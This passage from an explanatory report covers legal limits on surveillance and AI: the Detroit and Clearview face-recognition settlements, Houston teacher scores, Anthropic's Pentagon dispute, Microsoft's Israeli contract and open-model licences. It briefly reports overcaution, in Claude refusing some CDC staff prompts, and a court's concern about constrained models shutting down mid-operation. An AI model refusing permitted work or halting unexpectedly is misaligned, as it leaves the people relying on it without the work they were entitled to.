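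Other residents have sued the city that bought the cameras. The ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a case against San José over its network of nearly 500 cameras (404 Media's *ACLU and EFF Sue a City Blanketed With Flock Surveillance Cameras*). San José founded the GovAI Coalition and has expertise in buying AI, but it still faced a dispute over whether it should run such a large network at all.

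State governments can act faster and more widely than courts can, or than cities can through contracts. At the end of August 2026, Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Neither measure depended on what a city had negotiated. The California drivers are seeking a similarly broad order that would require Flock to stop sharing the state's plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. It would protect people who drive through any California city that uses Flock, including cities whose contracts have no terms on sharing.

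## Detroit, Clearview and Houston: limits won by suing

The California drivers suing Flock have no contract with the company, but they would have one if the case settled. A settlement is a contract in which one side drops its legal claims and the other promises something in return, usually money and sometimes a change in conduct. The person who sued is a party to the settlement, so she can enforce it without persuading a judge that she is a third-party beneficiary. To reach a settlement, she first needs a claim from outside contract law, such as one based on a constitutional right or a privacy statute.

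If a defendant breaks a private settlement, the other side usually has to file a new lawsuit for breach of contract. A judge can make enforcement easier in two ways. The first is to dismiss the case but keep the power to enforce the agreement, so that either side can file a motion in the same court. The second is to issue a consent order, which the ACLU's *Joint Motion for Entry of Consent Order and Dismissal* describes as "a court's recording of an agreement reached by the parties". The terms then have the force of a court order, so a defendant that ignores them can be punished for contempt.

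Detroit's 2024 settlement over face recognition took the first form, and Clearview AI's 2022 settlement took the second. The teachers' union's account of a 2017 settlement in Houston mentions no continuing role for the court.

### Robert Williams and the photo line-up

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in front of his wife and young daughters and locked him up for 30 hours. Metro Times reported that they accused him of stealing watches from a Shinola store in 2018, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to blurry surveillance images. Before the arrest, police had shown six photos to a Shinola employee, who picked Williams. The employee had not been there during the theft, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site.

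Even a real eyewitness would have added little evidence. The software selects someone because he looks like the person in the video, and the witness then selects whoever looks most like the person she remembers, so her choice seems to confirm the software's match but largely repeats it. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls the result "essentially" a rigged line-up.

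Under Detroit's policy since 2019, a face recognition match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. A search had returned her photo, and the victim then picked her from a line-up. Police could say that the match was not the sole basis for the arrest, because they also had a witness. The ACLU of Maryland wrote in a letter about another force's policy that police had been given this kind of warning about matches in most of the known wrongful arrests.

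The 2024 settlement targets the combination of match and line-up. Its text, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), commits the city to two police directives with these rules:

- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect.
- A match plus a line-up identification is not enough for an arrest. Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanding officers.
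- The line-up may not use the photo that the software found.
- Only someone who saw the suspect in person may take part as a witness. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time.

These rules would have stopped the Williams case at the line-up, since the employee had seen only the video. The directive also limits searches to certain violent crimes and home invasions, so police could not run one for shoplifting.

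For each search, examiners must also record the quality of the image and how many other photos of the same person were in the database. If the database held five other photos of Williams and the software matched only one, a defence lawyer could use that to challenge the match. Police must give the forms to the prosecutor when they charge someone, and the defence may then obtain them. Someone arrested and released without charge may never see them.

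The city also paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

### Detroit's record since 2024

Detroit police now use face recognition much less. BridgeDetroit reported in April 2026 that the department ran 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025. The 2025 figure was 91% lower than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the end of that year shows that all nine images were of Black men and records no policy violations. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) shows no searches between 1 January and 15 February.

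The department credits the stricter rules for the decline. That is plausible, but the police were already changing their procedures before the settlement, while Williams's suit was pending. The search forms attached to the settlement have a revision date of December 2023.

The report of no violations is weaker evidence because the department is judging its own conduct. It says its figures include searches that the Michigan State Police run on its behalf. When BridgeDetroit tried to find out how many of those searches the state police had run since 2020, they quoted $1,000 for the records. The directive requires the department to log its searches but to keep the logs for only one year.

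The settlement also required the department's civil rights division to examine, within 180 days, every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023, and to record what other evidence there was. If there was none beyond a match or a line-up, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The agreement does not require it to publish the findings or notify the people it arrested, so if the audit found others in Williams's position, they may not know. In April 2026, more than a year after the deadline, a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary.

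The court can enforce the agreement until 28 June 2028. Until then the city may not weaken the new protections, and it must show any proposed change to the ACLU's Michigan legal fund. After that, the police can ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules.

### What Clearview may still sell

Clearview AI sells access to a database of faceprints, numerical descriptions of faces that it makes from photos. In May 2020 the ACLU, its Illinois affiliate and four other groups sued the company under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act for collecting faceprints without consent. One of the groups works with survivors of sexual exploitation, who have particular reason to fear that a stranger could identify them from a photo.

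The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022) took effect on 11 May 2022. The table combines its terms with those of the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, the contract on which the order is based.

| Limit | Whom or what it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on private customers | Businesses and individuals anywhere in the US, with exceptions that the Illinois act allows | Permanent, unless a change in the law permits such sales |
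| Ban on Illinois customers | State and local agencies, including police, and all private entities in the state | 11 May 2027 |
| Photo filter | Photos whose data links them to Illinois | 11 May 2027 |
| Opt-out | Illinois residents who send Clearview a photo of themselves | No fixed date, but a change in the law can alter it |

The nationwide ban is the most valuable term because it applies far beyond the state whose law the groups sued under. It also covers free access, so Clearview cannot get around it by offering trial accounts.

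Clearview may still sell to federal agencies anywhere in the country, including Illinois, and to state and local police outside Illinois. Until May 2027, a Chicago detective cannot search the database, but a federal agent in the same city or a sheriff in Indiana can.

An Illinois resident can opt out of those searches, but she has to give Clearview another photo of herself to do so. The company must then block results that include her "to the best of Clearview's ability". She has no right to run a search to check whether the block worked.

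The deletion clause does less than its title suggests. Clearview agreed to delete the faceprints it held before it stopped serving private customers. But the same paragraph records the groups' understanding that the company "will re-create or already has recreated" them under the act's exemptions, and provides that this is not a breach.

The settlement does not require Clearview to report its sales, name its customers or allow an audit. A public records request might reveal a purchase by an Illinois police department, but an account held by a shop or a private investigator would be much harder to detect. Only the parties can enforce the settlement, which states that it gives no rights to anyone else. A survivor who learned of a forbidden sale would have to ask one of the six groups that sued to act. Clearview waived any argument that those groups lack standing to enforce the settlement.

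### Houston teachers and the scores nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015 Houston's school district rated many teachers with a value-added score, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher had improved her students' test results. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains the method. The software company SAS compared the average test-score growth of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories.

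Suppose a teacher's students fell three points short of average growth. If the standard error was 1.2, her result was −2.5 and she was in the lowest category. If it was 2, perhaps because she had fewer students, her result was −1.5 and she was one category higher.

In most of those years, the scores could make up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Four teachers received letters saying the school board had accepted a recommendation to dismiss them because of a lack of student progress or low value-added scores.

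A teacher could not find out whether her score was right. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores itself. The lawsuit let the teachers' expert see far more of the code than any teacher could, but the expert still could not reproduce the results. Each score also depended on other teachers' data, so an error in one teacher's record could change a colleague's score. The district told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

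The Houston Federation of Teachers and several members sued in 2014. They relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires a government employer to give staff with a legal interest in their jobs a fair chance to contest a dismissal. Texas teachers already had a right to a hearing with witnesses. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled in May 2017 that this might not be enough if the main evidence was a number they could not test. He cited an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests that they could not have redone because the laboratory's samples had been destroyed.

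The ruling allowed only the due process claim to go to trial. It rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging anyone. It also left SAS's trade secrets protected. Smith wrote that if a public agency bases dismissals on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

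The parties settled that October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district may not use value-added scores to dismiss a teacher while she is "unable to independently test or challenge the score". The district also agreed to set up a panel that includes faculty members to make recommendations on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. Education Week (2017) reported that the district would stop using "unverifiable" scores as a basis for firing teachers.

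This condition is well designed. It names no product, so it still applies if the district replaces SAS, whose contract it dropped in 2016. It also makes secrecy the employer's problem, because the district has to find a supplier willing to open its system or do without the scores in dismissals. The union's president said no contractor was willing or able to meet the standard. But the reported term covers only termination, so an unverifiable score could apparently still lower a teacher's rating or cost her a bonus.

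### What each settlement opens to inspection

| Settlement | What affected people can see | What they cannot see | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Weekly counts of searches, crimes and leads; an annual report; search forms, through the prosecutor, if police bring charges | The department's search logs and, so far, the findings of its audit | Williams, against the city |
| Clearview | Nothing beyond the opt-out form | Customers, searches and whether an opt-out worked | The six groups that sued |
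| Houston | Enough to test a score, if the district wants to use it for a dismissal | The method behind scores used for anything else | The union and the teachers who sued |

Of the three settlements, only Detroit's requires regular public reports. Any resident can read the weekly reports on the Board of Police Commissioners' website, but they contain only totals, not individual cases. The police must also give the board an annual public report that sums up the weekly figures and evaluates how well the technology works. A Houston teacher would get much more detailed information, but only when her job was at stake.

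### Can other people use the result?

Few people could have brought these cases. Williams had lawyers from the national ACLU, its Michigan affiliate and a University of Michigan law clinic, and his suit still took more than three years. The Houston union had more than 6,100 members. Much can also depend on the details of a case. Woodruff was arrested after the same sequence of match and line-up as Williams, but a judge dismissed her suit in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). The judge called the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but held that Woodruff had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The city had offered to settle before the ruling, and her lawyer planned to appeal.

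Some people cannot establish that software was involved. LaDonna Crutchfield sued over a January 2024 arrest that she blames on face recognition, but the police say they did not use it, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*.

A settlement also binds only the defendant that signs it. Other Michigan police forces don't have to follow Detroit's rules when they ask the state police to run searches. Ramis Wadood, one of Williams's lawyers, told BridgeDetroit that the problems his team fixed in Detroit were "popping up in cities, towns, and counties across the state".

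Lawyers who bring these cases hope that others will copy the terms, as Michael Steinberg, who directs the Michigan clinic, said of Detroit's rules in ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy*. The directives are detailed enough that another department could adopt them almost word for word, but a police chief who has not been sued has little reason to do so. A state law covers every force in the state, and at least 15 states now restrict or regulate police face recognition.

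Teachers had more success changing rules beyond a single employer when they sued the state. In a separate Texas case, four teacher associations challenged statewide appraisal rules that required districts to use four measures of student growth, including value-added data. The state agreed to delete that requirement (Mitchell, 2017, *ATPE settles lawsuit over state's teacher evaluation system*). The change affected every district using the state's appraisal system, but districts could still choose to use value-added scores.

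The Houston ruling may also help teachers elsewhere. *Houston, We Have a Lawsuit* (Paige and Amrein-Beardsley, 2020) points out that federal challenges to value-added scores had failed until then. Other courts can adopt the ruling's reasoning but do not have to, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled. Employees of private companies cannot use the ruling, since the due process right applies only against government.

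Lawsuits are better at forcing disclosure than at spreading rules. In June 2022 a magistrate judge ordered Detroit to hand over information that Williams's lawyers had requested, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The evidence showed that the city had no face recognition policy when it ran the search and had not trained its officers in the risks, as the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* recounts. Houston's teachers learned that their district had never checked the scores it used against them. Neither Williams nor the teachers had a contract that entitled them to these facts. However, the right to demand documents ends with the case, so people can keep checking only if the settlement lets them, and Clearview's settlement does not.

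The hardest problem is that the limits expire, so the defendant can simply wait. Detroit's board could keep the line-up rules after 2028, and several years with few searches might make that easier. In Illinois, Clearview may start selling to local police again on 11 May 2027. The six groups have promised not to sue over the company's existing practices as long as it complies with the settlement. They can ask the court to loosen that promise after the ban ends, but only if a new law restricts such sales.

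## Anthropic, Microsoft and military customers: limits set by the seller

An AI company that forbids certain military uses does so in usage terms it writes itself. The people these limits would protect have no rights under them, so an American whom the military watches with AI cannot enforce them, and neither can a farmer abroad whom an autonomous drone mistakes for a fighter. By contrast, a union can take an employer to arbitration, and the groups that sued Clearview can go back to court. The seller can also waive its terms, and a powerful customer can press it to do so.

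In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, pressed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to give up its last two limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the department excluded the company's products. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

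### Two limits in a usage policy

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's account of the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A usage policy set the limits on military use, and the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon through their own platforms had accepted it.

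By January 2026 this policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

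In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

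Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, exchanged draft terms by email for three months. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

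At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

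Nobody had accused the Pentagon of breaking either limit. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was over whether it had to promise this to a supplier. Anthropic could defend the limits only by refusing to sell without them, which could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for the same purposes.

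### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and challenges to each go to a different court, as the law firm Jones Walker explains. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases at once.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Purchases covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Federal purchasing more widely |
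| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | A federal trial court (Judge Lin) | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (three judges) |
| First ruling | 26 March 2026: blocks the designation for the time being | 8 April 2026: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August 2026: for Anthropic on almost every claim | 25 September 2026: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

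Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk under section 3252.

The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the real danger was a future version that had been tampered with. But the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version before anyone can use it.

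Lin also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for suppliers essential to national defence, and Michael had kept negotiating after the designation. According to news reports Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model by April.

However, her ruling does not protect the two limits. The Pentagon can still choose another supplier, and the ruling does not require it to accept Anthropic's terms.

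The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition against that decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court rejected both petitions in September.

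The judges disagreed over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the system. Anthropic argued that the list describes hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority gave the statute's words neutral meanings. "Manipulate" can mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" can mean declining to allow it. On this reading, only Anthropic's conduct matters, not its motives.

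Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

Katsas's concern applies more to a model trained to refuse certain tasks than to a usage policy. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A usage policy cannot cause a failure like that, because it does not stop the model from answering when an officer types a forbidden request.

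Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group, was also alarmed by the ruling, though it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson identified a serious problem with relying on sellers to police their customers. A seller needs some power to cut off a customer that breaks its terms, and the Pentagon can now cite that power as a reason to exclude the seller.

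Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

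As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The argument over "all lawful uses"

The government's best argument is that laws and accountable officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI. The Constitution and surveillance statutes already restrict spying on Americans, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. A company that adds its own rules puts its judgement above that of officials whom voters can remove, at least indirectly.

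Relying on a supplier's permission could also be dangerous. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy itself. But a rule that needs emergency exceptions is poorly suited to combat, because a commander facing a swarm of drones cannot wait for a company to approve one.

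The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon's position. In the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its technology.

Anthropic based its case partly on its experience training and testing Claude, which it believed was not reliable enough to conduct lethal attacks without human control. It also argued that surveillance law is out of date. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone location records and use AI to turn them into a detailed history of where millions of people sleep, worship and seek medical care. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

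"All lawful uses" is therefore a weaker limit than it sounds. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, and "appropriate levels" of judgement does not necessarily require a person to approve each strike. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what surveillance is lawful, often in secret. But a company's usage policy is not a secure alternative. Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions before it refused to go further, and another company might have given up all of them.

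The government's argument supports buying from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon needed to designate Anthropic a security risk, particularly as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. In its rehearing request, Anthropic warned that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

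Both cases were about the company's rights: its speech, reputation and eligibility for contracts. The ACLU and other civil liberties groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but neither court had to consider whether a person under surveillance could enforce the usage policy. That person would probably have no claim, like the jobseekers in *Martinez*.

### What rival suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Axios reported that month that Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted an "all lawful use" standard for classified work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

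The contract language OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced added wording against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The weapons term adds little, because it applies only where a law or policy already requires human control. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the contract would permit whatever the new policy allowed. The surveillance term is firmer because it forbids a specific use, though the word "intentionally" makes it arguable whether the term covers information on Americans that an agency collects while watching someone else.

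OpenAI also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, run its own safety checks and keep staff with security clearances involved. In a message to Anthropic's employees, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He was attacking a competitor on the day it won the business his company had lost, so his view deserves somewhat less weight. Such an arrangement could give a seller a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had, depending on what the checks cover and whether the seller may act on the results.

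The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for government agencies, proposed a standard AI clause in March 2026. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms. It would also have barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

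Terms like these would affect far more than weapons. If a developer's usage policy forbade customers from cutting off someone's benefits without human review, a federal agency could ignore that rule under the March draft as long as no law required the review. The draft did more to protect the government's own interests. It would have stopped suppliers from using government data to train their models, but that would not help a claimant who lost her benefits.

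City purchasing terms can restrict both the seller and the officials who use a system, but the GSA draft mostly restricted the seller. It would have removed private limits without replacing them with public ones, which weakens the argument that limits belong in law.

### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, with the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The recordings were on servers in the Netherlands and Ireland.

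Microsoft's standard terms of service forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company brought in outside lawyers to investigate the Guardian's report. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of it. Microsoft had therefore disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

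That was fast compared with the 21 months between the first grievance at Politico and the agreement to shut down its tools. Microsoft decided for itself that a customer had broken its terms, so it did not need an arbitrator. It could also enforce the decision because the data and software were on servers it controlled. Anthropic could not switch off the models running on Pentagon systems.

Microsoft did not find the breach through its own monitoring. In May 2025 it had announced that an earlier review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. That review was about a somewhat different question, but it evidently did not uncover the stored calls. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside both the company and Israeli intelligence. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's reporting drew on information Microsoft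 could not obtain itself because of its privacy commitments to customers.

Microsoft's investigators used the company's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and did not read what the unit had stored. Such records can show that a customer is storing an unusual amount of data in the Netherlands, but not whose voices are in the data.

Employees had been trying to end Microsoft's work with the Israeli military for more than a year. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid organised protests, and the company fired several participants, some after a sit-in at Smith's office in August 2025. The effect of the protests is difficult to separate from that of the reporting. The protests came first and had not led Microsoft to withdraw any services, while the Guardian's story prompted a new review within days. But the campaign kept attention on the subject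 inside the company, and insiders gave the reporters some of their evidence. Workers therefore mattered, even though no collective agreement entitled them to information about the contract or protected them when they objected.

The remedy was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands soon after the first story, before Microsoft disabled anything. It also reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. There is no sign that the surveillance stopped when Microsoft's part in it ended.

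Microsoft's terms did not entitle people in Gaza to learn whether the unit had stored their calls, to have the recordings deleted or to receive compensation. European data protection law might give them a better claim because the servers were in the European Union, but that right would come from legislation rather than the contract.

### Can a seller audit a military customer?

How much a seller can find out depends mainly on who runs the system. The first and third rows below draw on evidence in the San Francisco case, and the second draws on Microsoft's investigation.

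| Where the AI or data sits | What the seller can see | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's ordinary commercial service | Activity that its safeguards flag as harmful | Sometimes intervene while it is happening |
| A customer's account on the seller's cloud | Bills, storage volumes and its own staff's messages, but normally not the content | Disable services |
| A classified system, such as one running Claude | Neither prompts nor risk scores | Stop supplying new models |

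When a customer uses a model for classified work, the seller mostly has to rely on what the customer or another contractor chooses to tell it. A developer has even less information when a customer downloads an open model.

Asking questions can also count against a supplier. An Anthropic executive once raised Claude's use in a military operation with a company that supplied software to the Pentagon. It is unclear from the record whether the executive's concern was law, ethics or the model's reliability, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode in his memo as evidence of a "hostile posture". Other suppliers that read the memo may decide not to ask similar questions.

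A workable audit would have to keep military secrets from the seller. It could start with the risk scores that a safeguard already records for prompts in the version of Claude made for national security customers. Anthropic cannot see these scores, and the safeguard cannot block anything. The Pentagon's inspector general, or an outside auditor with security clearance, could examine a sample of high-scoring prompts and report only how many broke the agreed limits. The Hollywood writers' agreement uses a similar method for streaming figures.

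The auditor would miss a great deal if she saw only risk scores. An analyst who asks a model to match two lists of addresses may be correcting a payroll error or tracking people who attended a protest. Mass surveillance can consist of thousands of such requests, none of which looks alarming. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from, how many people it covers and who approved the project. To check the limit on autonomous weapons, she would need the weapon's own records showing whether a person authorised each attack.

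The customer would have to agree to all of this, and a seller whose competitors accept "all lawful uses" has little bargaining power to demand it. Congress would be in a better position because it could require an independent audit of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons whichever company supplied the model. The Pentagon could not then avoid the audit by changing suppliers.

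## Licences on open models and community data

Microsoft could cut off an Israeli military unit because the unit kept its data on Microsoft's servers. A developer that publishes an open model gives up that power, because anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run them on their own computer. The developer can still attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as developers have done for tens of thousands of models. But applications built on these models rarely include those terms, and the people the bans are meant to protect cannot enforce them. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has kept more control over its speech tools by making people sign an agreement before using them.

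### How a ban travels with a model

A Responsible AI Licence, or RAIL, lets people use and modify a model, but its behavioural-use clauses ban certain uses, and each user must pass these bans on to the next. The licence for StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, is typical. BigCode, the research collaboration that developed StarCoder, lets anyone copy it, change it and sell products based on it without paying, but bans 14 kinds of use. These include creating malware, spreading false information to harm others, and leaving asylum decisions entirely to software.

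A developer who shares StarCoder or a modified version of it may choose a different licence, but that licence must contain the bans or similar ones that serve the same purpose. The developer must also provide a copy of the original licence. BigCode based its licence on an older one from BigScience, which required the bans to appear as an "enforceable provision" in any agreement about the model. BigCode's version gives lawyers more freedom to fit the bans into contracts they already use.

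The malware ban shows how this should work. The first three steps below follow an example in BigCode's guidance for users, and the fourth is invented.

1. A company wants to build a coding assistant. It must accept BigCode's licence, including the malware ban, before it can download StarCoder.
2. The company trains the model further. The licence treats the result as a modification of StarCoder, so the ban still applies.
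3. The company sells the assistant as an online service. It must put the ban, or an equivalent, in its terms of service.
4. A customer uses the assistant to write ransomware, which locks a hospital's files. The company can close the customer's account for breaking its terms.

If the company had left the ban out of its terms, BigCode would have a good claim against it. BigCode would probably have a weak claim against the customer, who agreed only to the company's terms and never copied the model. The hospital has no contract with anyone in this chain, but it can go to the police because spreading ransomware is a crime. An asylum seeker rejected by software may have no such alternative if the law where she applied allows automated decisions. StarCoder's licence also forbids that use, but it does not entitle her to enforce the ban.

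### The case for licensing, and who does it

The RAIL Initiative was founded in 2019, according to its *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) made the original case for behavioural-use licences. They argued that companies had published many ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them. Legislators could pass enforceable rules, but only after long deliberation and often without much technical knowledge. A developer could write a licence at once and base it on what it knew about its own model's weaknesses.

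One proposed licence clause covers a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States. The model forecasts badly elsewhere, so the clause forbids its use in any other region. Another proposal would ban the use of image-description software to identify things for visually impaired people, because the software guesses when it sees something unfamiliar and a wrong description could put those users in danger.

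A court could apply either clause fairly easily. The licence for JSON, a common data format, instead requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". Contractor and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce this, since most users can convince themselves that they are not evil. They advised developers to use objective criteria and, if breaches would be hard to detect, to require annual audits or regular reports of use. StarCoder's licence requires neither. Reporting would burden a student using a free model for a weekend project, and someone at BigCode would have to read the reports.

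By 2025 the number of models with these licences was growing, but the licences were losing share to ordinary open-source ones. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,704,180 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of those, 12.1%, or about 79,000, had behavioural-use clauses, which ban certain uses, and 61.5% had a standard open-source licence, which permits any use. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), had counted about 41,700 models with such clauses in January 2024, or 24% of licensed models.

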